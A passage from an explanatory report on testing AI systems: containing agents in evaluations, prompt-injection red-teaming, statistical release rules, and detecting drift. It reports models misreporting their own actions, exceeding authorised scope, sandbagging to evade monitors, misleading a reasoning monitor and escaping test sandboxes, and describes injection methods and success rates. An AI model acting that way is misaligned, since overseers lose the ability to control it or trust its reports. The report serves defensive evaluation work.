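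In every case, the agents got out by a route that people had provided, deliberately or by mistake. Missing controls explain more of the 2026 failures than any general failure of isolation. The case for a general failure is stronger for tests that need a real connection, because the tester then depends partly on the model's behavior, which is still unreliable. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

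### Checks, monitors, records and contracts

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox that, by default, can connect only to the model's own interface. It also asks them to verify this before every evaluation and to let the model try to escape under close supervision, inside a second sandbox with no internet, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

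Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. This takes little work compared with rebuilding a network, and it addresses a problem common to all three groups: OpenAI's agents faced tasks that no model had solved, some of AISI's tasks had misleading prompts, and some of Irregular's targets were unreachable. Finally, testers should use the prompt to give an order, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid making claims about the environment. In its prompts for the Irregular tests, Anthropic told the models that there was no connection, which gave them a reason to dismiss real systems as part of the exercise.

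Live monitoring has to be fast. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, the attackers carried out 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 80 every half-hour. An alert alone would have left time for dozens more actions. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

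A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested one such monitor on the old transcripts, and it missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning misled it into treating the environment as simulated. Testers should therefore watch network traffic and account activity too. AISI was alerted by unusual traffic, and OpenAI by unusual use of its internal accounts.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* identifies poor record-keeping as another failure. Anthropic had to search transcripts for signs of internet access because it had no reliable list of the runs that were online. If it had kept a record of each run, it could have found them with a simple query. Besides the zone's configuration, the furniture shop should keep each run's exact prompt, network log and transcript, a list of the safeguards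 switched off, and the result of a connection test made just before the start. Irregular's configuration was meant to be offline, so a record copied from the plan would have wrongly listed the runs as offline.

A company that hires an outside tester should have a contract that names the party that checks the connection, sets how long the tester keeps its records, and lets the client inspect them later. The contract should also require the tester to warn every client when one client finds a fault in a shared environment. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and OpenAI heard from Irregular two days later. Without Anthropic's review, OpenAI might have heard much later.

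METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents. They would establish which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed, then look for the cause in the model's training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, after a narrower one that establishes the basic facts. METR's six days at OpenAI were closer to the narrower kind. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, with access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

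## Which attacks should be tested, and when is a version safe enough to release?

Once the testing zone is secure, staff have to choose which attacks to run in it. They can derive the list from a threat model, which briefly describes who might attack the system, what each attacker wants and what each can access.

### From a threat model to a test plan

The bank's fraud classifier and the furniture shop's refund assistant need different tests:

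| System and attack | What the attacker controls | What the testers do | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: evasion | The amount, time and merchant of a purchase | Alter those details in known frauds | The fraud scores below the blocking threshold |
| Classifier: poisoning | Some reports of which payments were genuine | Retrain a copy with a few false reports added | The copy misses the fraud that the reports protect |
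| Classifier: extraction | Many small payments, and a view of which ones the bank declines | Train an imitation on the same answers | Evasions that fool the imitation also fool the original |
| Assistant: prompt injection | Reviews, delivery notes and emails that the assistant reads | Plant instructions in each of these | The assistant takes the attacker's chosen action |
| Assistant: data leakage | A customer's own chat | Ask in many ways for other people's orders | A canary record appears in a reply or an outgoing request |
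| Assistant: misuse of tools | A customer's own chat | Press for refunds that the policy forbids | The simulated payment system records one |

The second column keeps the tests realistic. For example, a thief can't change the age of a stolen account, so an evasion that needs an older account is no threat. The last column describes events that software can check, because an agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which most attacks had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model usually judged the reply.

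The honest user's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and every detail, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. In the second situation, the attacker's text can pass for ordinary data. Tests that use only precise requests would therefore understate the risk.

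### Fixed suites, automated attackers and people

A fixed suite is a stored list of attacks that software replays against every release. Running it takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned. But a defence can block the stored attacks by matching their wording and still fail against new ones.

An automated attacker can write attacks that a fixed test suite doesn't include. In AutoDojo, a language model uses the results of earlier attempts to infer the likely type of defence and write another attack. It receives only the number of successes and has six rounds per target. The defence PIGuard blocked every attack in the fixed suite, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it.

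In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind assigned 16 agents to each scenario. The agents worked in eight teams and had shared notes, rankings of the best attempts so far and a total of 320 attempts.

Human testers still find attacks that automated searches miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated search with human testers on a selection of defended scenarios. The search broke 69% of them and the human testers broke all of them, although the human result combines the efforts of more than 500 contest entrants.

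*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive" attacker. Machine-learning researchers usually mean one who knows how the defence works, while security specialists mean one who refines an attack through repeated attempts. Testers should have both advantages, so they should be able to see the system's filters and try again after each failure.

A system can score well in testing only because the attacker is weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier attack programs, which learn from their successes, never succeeded against leading models and so had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, reports the same problem with attacks on its own method and does not count the failed attacks as evidence of robustness. A simple precaution is to run the attacker first against a copy of the system with its defences off.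 If the attacker can't break that copy, its failure against the real release is little evidence that the release is safe.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a true chance $p$ of success, a clean run of $n$ attempts has probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes that probability 5%:

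$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This is good evidence against the idea that anyone can easily hijack any agent, but the true rate across the two models could still be about 2.1%, or higher if the attempts were related.

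The attacker needs only one success. With $k$ independent attempts, the chance of getting it is $1-(1-p)^k$:

| True rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

As many as 87% of attackers who make 200 attempts each could therefore still succeed against a release that passed the test of 300 attempts. Buyers should ask suppliers for the success rate over as many attempts as an attacker could make. Not all suppliers publish it. In May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection.

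### When attempts aren't independent

Three hundred attempts may be 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas. If one wording fails, the others probably will too, so the test contains less information than its size suggests. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. With $m=30$ and $\rho=0.2$, the 300 attempts give about as much information as 44 independent attempts, and the highest success rate compatible with the results rises from 1% to roughly 7%. A test with no successes gives no estimate of $\rho$, so the testers have to use an estimate from an earlier test or assume a cautious value.

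The attacker's 63% chance of success can be too high or too low, depending on the scenario. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but all the successes came from 13 of the 37 scenarios. If people spread their attempts evenly and the other 24 scenarios were unbreakable, the success rate in the 13 would be about 1.4%. An attacker who made 200 attempts at one of those 13 would then have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and no chance in the other 24. The average chance over all 37 would be only 33%, which understates the risk to a company whose product resembles one of the 13.

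Learning improves an attacker's chances. Kurakin and colleagues' agents broke 13% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. If their probability of success per attempt had stayed constant, they would have broken at most 26% by the 320th attempt, but they broke 34%. With only 100 scenarios, part of the gap may be due to chance. Attackers also reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models.

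### How defences have fared

Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt, the attack success rate rose from about 1% under a fixed suite of attacks to over 95%. For a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard held up better than the other filters, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time. The attackers were deliberately powerful. For example, attacks on filters could use the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't see. The results show that the defences can fail, but not how often they would fail against an ordinary criminal.

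Two large contests run by the security company Gray Swan provide evidence from human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, which included both attacks typed directly into a chat and hidden attacks.

| Contest | Participants | Models | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (3.4%) |
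| Late 2025, hidden instructions only | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) |

The two contests used different tasks and models, so their similar percentages don't show that security stayed the same. Participants broke every model in both contests. When the organisers of the first contest replayed a selection of its best attacks, ten attempts were enough to break most models on nearly every task. In the second contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants in the second contest could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take, advantages that real attackers seldom have.

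Gray Swan has repeated the second contest, with rounds up to August 2026 listed in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do much better on it. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks carried over from the contest work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then tested whether stronger automated attackers could do better:

| Model under attack | Scenarios broken by Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Broken by Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Broken by Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
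|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |

The top row is the most important result for a release decision, because a tester with the weaker attacker would have reported a perfect score. But the figures overstate the danger to a finished product, because Google had switched off the defences outside its models and the attackers asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. In a separate trial against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each.

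Some defences limit what an agent may do, whatever it has read. Progent, for example, permits only tool calls that fit a policy drawn from the user's request. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent's developers measured success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% when they attacked it adaptively. Ma and colleagues measured 7.7% in a different set-up, still far below the 28.0% for PIGuard. Progent reduced the agent's task completion rate by up to seven percentage points, and a similar defence, DRIFT, reduced it by as much as 25. For the shop, these results are a good reason to restrict the refund tool before spending more on training the model to recognise attacks.

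### A release rule

The team should set pass marks before testing starts and make them stricter where a failure would do more damage. There is no agreed scale. The shop might use this one:

| Severity | Example | Pass mark | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Money leaves the shop, or a customer's data leaks | No successes in 600 varied attempts, and limits outside the model hold every time | No release |
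| Serious | The assistant promises a refund that the shop doesn't owe | At most two successes in 600 | Release only with a named exception |
| Minor | The assistant recommends a rival's sofa | No worse than the current release | The owner decides |

Two successes in 600 independent attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of about 1%. Even with no successes, the true rate could be 0.5%, and an attacker with 200 attempts would then get through 63% of the time. A clean test of this size is therefore not enough when the possible harm is critical. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts with no successes. It is easier to make the payment system reject any refund larger than the order's price, and then test that rule directly.

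The team also has to set the number of attempts in advance and count every run. A release that fails 1% of attempts on average has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts with no failures. If the team can repeat a failed test, the chance of at least one clean result in three runs is 75%. After a failure, someone must change the release before the team repeats the whole test.

Scoring needs care when a program can't check the outcome. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool language models used as judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as a jailbreak, meaning that it got a model to break its own safety rules, only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The best attack method still succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of the harmful requests, depending on the model.

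Like other exceptions in the registry, a named exception needs an end date. It should also record who accepts the risk, why, and what protects customers in the meantime.

Any significant change calls for a retest, including a change of settings. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A company that turned the mode off to save money could lose that protection without changing the model.

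An unchanged release also needs retesting. The share of scenarios broken on Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0% to 13% when only the attacker improved, so a pass should have an expiry date. Tests also change. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests after releasing GPT-6 Astra and published the model's results on the new versions. The shop should run its current release on any new test so that it can compare the next release fairly.

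Every past incident should become a permanent test. After the assistant promised refunds on made-to-order sofas, the shop would save the conversation without the customer's details, write a dozen variations and record the correct answer. Variations are needed because a filter could learn the original wording, and keeping some of them from the developers makes the test harder to tune for. The collection should also include new attacks found elsewhere. Google, for example, catalogues attacks that its own testers and outside programmes find against its Workspace products.

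### A failed test that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October inside ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model misreported its own actions.

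Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, being less likely to give up before finishing a task. Persistence is useful only while an agent stays within its permissions, so averaging the two scores might have hidden the problem. With separate pass marks, a gain in one score cannot offset a loss in the other.

OpenAI had treated the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra had reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Access limits and filters can restrict the use of a dangerous skill, but they help less when a model exceeds its instructions during permitted work.

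After the failed tests, OpenAI kept the base model for future versions and planned to find the cause, then train the model further with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The case shows that a developer will cancel a planned launch over test results. It is less useful as an example for others to follow because the press accounts omit the scores and the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results.

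### Models that recognise a test

A release rule depends on the system behaving in production as it did in the test. This is a safe assumption for the bank's classifier, which gives the same transaction the same score in either place. A language model, however, can detect signs of a test, such as a customer name that looks invented or a website with only three pages, and may behave differently as a result.

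The newsletter Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as "remarkably aware of being evaluated", which raises the concern that it behaved well to pass. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in adversarial tests of monitoring, the model sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, says the model could also shorten its written reasoning disproportionately when testers merely told it that a monitor was present.

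Awareness of being tested can also make a model's results look worse than its real behaviour. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI found that the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports AISI's caution that the model may have carried out the attacks partly because it recognised that the setting wasn't real. AISI still counted them as failures to follow instructions. Because awareness can bias results in either direction, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the score.

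Testers can measure part of the effect of a model recognising a test by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the attack success rates differ, the model is responding to the signs. Equal rates are weaker evidence that it isn't, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Old customer chats, with the names changed and an attack added, are more convincing test material than invented chats.

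The remaining uncertainty is another reason to release a new version in stages. For models with advanced cyber skills, OpenAI requires safeguards that can quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions, as a second layer behind the model's training. The shop's refund limit is a smaller safeguard of the same kind, because the payment system applies it whether or not the assistant treats the situation as a test.

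## How is drift detected, and what do the measurements mean?

Drift can make a model perform worse even when the release hasn't changed. Nirujan and colleagues point out that processor and memory readings can stay normal while performance falls, so staff have to measure the data and the model's answers directly.

### Three kinds of change

Write $X$ for what a lender knows about an applicant and $Y$ for whether that applicant later defaults. Then $P(X)$ describes the mix of applicants, $P(Y)$ the overall default rate, and $P(Y\mid X)$ the default rate among applicants with a given profile. The full distribution splits in two ways:

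$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

Statisticians classify a change by which factor moves.

| Change | What moves | Lending example | What the lender sees before the loans run their course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | $P(X)$, while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed | An advert attracts more students, who repay as students always have | More students |
| Frequency of outcomes (label shift) | $P(Y)$, while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed | More borrowers default, but defaulters look the way they always did | More applicants who resemble past defaulters |
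| Relation (concept drift) | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Interest rates rise, and people with the same profile as last year's borrowers default more often | Possibly nothing |

In practice, different types of drift often occur together. Suppose fraud rises from 0.1% to 0.3% of payments, and the classifier still catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. The share of flagged payments that are fraudulent rises from 7% to 19%. The classifier has not changed, but a flagged payment is now more likely to be fraud, so $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed along with $P(Y)$.

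### Waiting for the outcome

Concept drift can stay hidden because the model computes its scores from $X$ alone. If this year's applications resemble last year's, the scores will too, even when more borrowers default.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. The lender has to wait 12 months before it can compare the number of defaults with the expected five.

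Even then, the count is weak evidence. If the prediction was right, ten or more customers will default only about 3% of the time, so ten is a reasonable alarm level. But if the true risk has doubled to 10%, fewer than ten will default about 45% of the time. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Banks therefore watch the inputs in the meantime, but this can mislead them. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a warning sign. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, so every applicant gains an enquiry and appears riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. Two real shifts can also cancel out if one raises the average predicted risk and the other lowers it, so an analyst who watches only the average would miss both.

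### The population stability index

The most widely used measure in credit risk is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts a variable into $B$ bins and compares the share of cases in each bin when the model was built, $q_i$, with the share now, $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{B}(p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the lender divided applicants into four equal income bands, and the shares have since moved:

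| Income band | When built | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

The lowest and highest bands both moved by 15 percentage points, but the highest contributes almost twice as much because the logarithm depends on ratios. If a bin empties, the index is undefined, and the analyst has to merge bins or use another measure.

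By convention, an index below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. The lender's 0.23 is just below the top band. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues trace these thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis and call them arbitrary (*The Population Resemblance Statistic*, 2023). Yurdakul objects that people use them without considering the rates of false alarms and missed changes (*Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, 2018).

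Both rates depend heavily on sample size. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the index's approximate distribution when nothing has changed, for samples of $n$ old and $m$ new cases:

$$\mathrm{PSI}\sim\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\chi^2_{B-1}.$$

With four bins, chance alone pushes the index above these values 5% of the time:

| Cases in each sample | Index that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
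|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.00016 |

With 50 applicants in each sample, the lender would get an index of 0.23 or more about 13% of the time even if nothing had changed. With 1,000 in each, chance could not plausibly explain an index that high. With 100,000, even a shift of half a percentage point from the highest band to the lowest, which gives an index of about 0.0002, is statistically significant but of no practical interest.

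Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes, with 10 bins. With 50 cases and no real change, the index passed 0.25, the threshold for rebuilding a model, in 23.6% of runs. With 500 cases and a real shift, it passed 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs. However, that shift had a true index of 0.1, on the border of the band that calls for an investigation, so a threshold of 0.25 should miss it.

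It is more useful to ask whether a distribution has changed by more than we can tolerate than whether it has changed at all. Potgieter and colleagues propose a statistic based on this idea, which lets the analyst specify the largest acceptable change in any bin. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to explain to a manager. In the income example, the overlap is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%, so a fifth of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old mix.

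### Detectors that need no bins

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a numerical variable in two samples directly. For every value $z$, it takes the share of cases at or below $z$ in each sample, and its statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D=\sup_z\left|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|.$$

In the income example, the share of applicants in the two lowest bands rose from 50% to 70%. This 20-point gap is the largest at any band edge, so $D$ is at least 0.20. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, $D$ would exceed about 0.06 only 5% of the time if the income distribution had not changed.

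Neither measure works directly on images or customer chats. For those, analysts first run an embedding model, which places similar items close together. One common distance between two collections of embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy. With $k$ as a score that is high for similar items, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k}_{\text{old,old}}+\overline{k}_{\text{new,new}}-2\,\overline{k}_{\text{old,new}},$$

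where each bar is an average over pairs. If the old and new chats come from the same source, a new chat resembles old chats as closely as it resembles other new ones, and the result is near zero. To see how large a value chance can produce, the analyst can use the same shuffling test as for a substituted model. The embedding model must stay fixed, because replacing it would move every point while the customers stayed the same.

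Only monitors that use true outcomes can detect concept drift reliably. A simple one for a stream of cases is a running sum. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the classifier got case $t$ wrong and 0 if it got it right. If the normal error rate is 2% and the bank tolerates one point more, it computes

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-0.03)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches, say, 10. At the normal rate the sum keeps falling back to zero. If errors rise to 5%, it grows by 0.02 per case on average and reaches 10 after about 500 cases. A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms and slower detection. None of this shortens the wait for outcomes: if customers take 45 days to report a fraud, the alarm comes at least 45 days late.

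### How well the detectors perform

The fullest comparison of detection methods here is an old one, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). It altered the test sets of two standard collections of small images by adding noise, rotating images, making adversarial changes or removing part of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change. One method applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the probabilities that an existing classifier gave each possible label, and another applied them to raw pixels. A third trained a new classifier to tell old images from new ones.

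| New images available | Existing classifier's probabilities | Raw pixels | Old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

The best method also needs the least extra computation, because a deployed classifier already produces the probabilities it uses. Maximum mean discrepancy, with the best representation tested, detected 43% of the shifts with 100 images and 61% with 1,000. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. The shifts were artificial changes to images, so these percentages won't carry over to loan decisions or chat systems.

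In more recent work on credit risk, Karasan and Hekimoğlu compared the stability index with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that can be calculated even when a bin is empty in one sample. In simulations with 200 cases in each sample, the divergence raised a false alarm in about 4.3% of tests and the index in up to 6.1%, against a target of 5%. The index detected a real shift slightly more often, 32% of the time against 27%. Both missed more than two-thirds of the real shifts, so getting more data matters more than which measure is used. The researchers recommend at least 400 cases in each sample.

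### Too many alarms, and alarms that don't matter

A bank that tests 300 input variables every day at the 5% level should expect 15 false alarms a day. If it used the customary 0.25 threshold with 10 bins and only 50 cases a day, Potgieter and colleagues' simulation implies about 71 false alarms a day, and staff who get that many soon stop reading them.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each test then uses a significance level of $0.05/300\approx0.00017$, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. That still allows about 18 false-alarm days a year, and the bank will miss more real changes at the stricter level. It often helps more to test only the model's output scores and the dozen inputs that affect them most. The bank can also require an alarm to repeat the next day. At the 5% level,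 if the days were independent, that would cut the 15 false alarms to fewer than one.

A real shift can also be harmless. If the fraud classifier is equally accurate on domestic and foreign payments, a holiday season can change the mix of payments without affecting its overall accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in photographs of objects on a turntable. They trained a classifier on views from one half of the circle and tested it on the other half. The detectors correctly detected a large shift, but the classifier did as well on the second half as on the first.

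They also found a shift in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value was $2.7\times10^{-10}$, far below the corrected threshold, but the shift had a negligible effect on accuracy.

To find out whether a shift matters, someone has to check some of the model's answers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new cases that look least like the old ones and measuring the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred cases. This works for images, which a person can label on sight, but a lender can't label a loan until the borrower has had time to default.

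### Do models age?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how models deteriorate if nobody retrains them. They used 32 datasets and four standard model types: linear regression, random forest, boosted decision trees and a neural network. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model some time later. They then divided the later error by the error at training time.

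Quality fell in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly, some worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, and others kept a reasonable typical error while their worst errors grew. On one dataset, the neural network broke down after about a year while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout, so the decline depended on the model as well as the data.

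The 91% calls for some caution because the 32 datasets were far from independent. Fifteen covered flight delays at US airports and 11 covered share prices. Share prices are also a hard case for a random forest, which can't predict a price higher than any in its training data and so fails on any share that keeps rising. All the models predicted numbers, and none was a language model.

The expected error of a fixed model can rise only if the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes, so Vela and colleagues can't be literally right that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift alone can't explain. Their evidence supports the narrower and more useful claim that a chart of the data doesn't show which models are about to fail. They chose datasets without abrupt changes, and many models failed anyway, while others stayed accurate despite obvious trends and seasonal patterns. Drift in an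 input alone is therefore not a good reason for a bank to retrain a model, and inputs that look stable don't show that the model is sound.

### Watching a language model

The furniture shop's assistant has no default date that settles whether an answer was right. The shop can combine three sources of evidence.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set, rerun on a schedule | A change in the system | New kinds of question |
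| Graded sample of live chats | A change in the system or in what customers ask | Rare faults, unless the sample is large |
| Customer complaints | Problems that nobody thought to test | Wrong answers that customers believe |

*ChatLog* (2023), an early reference-set project, put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT, some daily and some monthly. Because the questions never change, a reference set can't detect drift in what users ask. If customers start asking about a new range of garden furniture, the shop's score on its 600 questions will stay the same while the live answers get worse.

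A graded sample covers the new questions, but it takes more work than teams tend to expect. If 95% of answers are normally good, the shop needs to grade about 1,050 chats from before the change and another 1,050 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 92%. Most teams would use another language model as the grader, and that model can change too. The shop should pin the grader's version and have it regrade a fixed set of old replies each week.

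Complaints should go into the same report, counted per thousand chats so that a busy week doesn't look like a bad one.

### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of behaviour change, though the models it covers are now several generations old. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some scores rose and others fell. On questions about prime numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. In a program that searched Wikipedia for answers, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had often ignored the program's required format.

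Many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study showed that the model's behaviour had changed, not that it had become less capable. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", regardless of the number, so both were bad at the task. They also found that the study had marked code as a failure if the model added any text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

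The figures above come from Chen and colleagues' revised study, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites and still shows the large fall on primes. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, half or more of which are even and easy to spot. A model could score 84% on that mixture and still do poorly on the hard cases.

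The criticism proved right about code. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but once the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it is very hard to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

The fall to 10% was still a failure for a company whose software runs the code automatically, even if the code inside the extra text was good. A reference set should therefore test the whole path from question to usable result. It should also record how often the same version of a model gives different answers to the same question. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, 3% to 7% of its answers changed, compared with 27% between versions.

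The study that reported the fall in performance on prime numbers compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered at the same time. Customers who used OpenAI's programming interface could therefore have stayed on the March version, though only for some months. But Cesarano and Monperrus cite the fall as a case in which customers couldn't select the earlier version.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) provides better evidence that quality can fall without a new model version. It describes faults in the software and servers that ran the company's Claude models.

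| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Corrected from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

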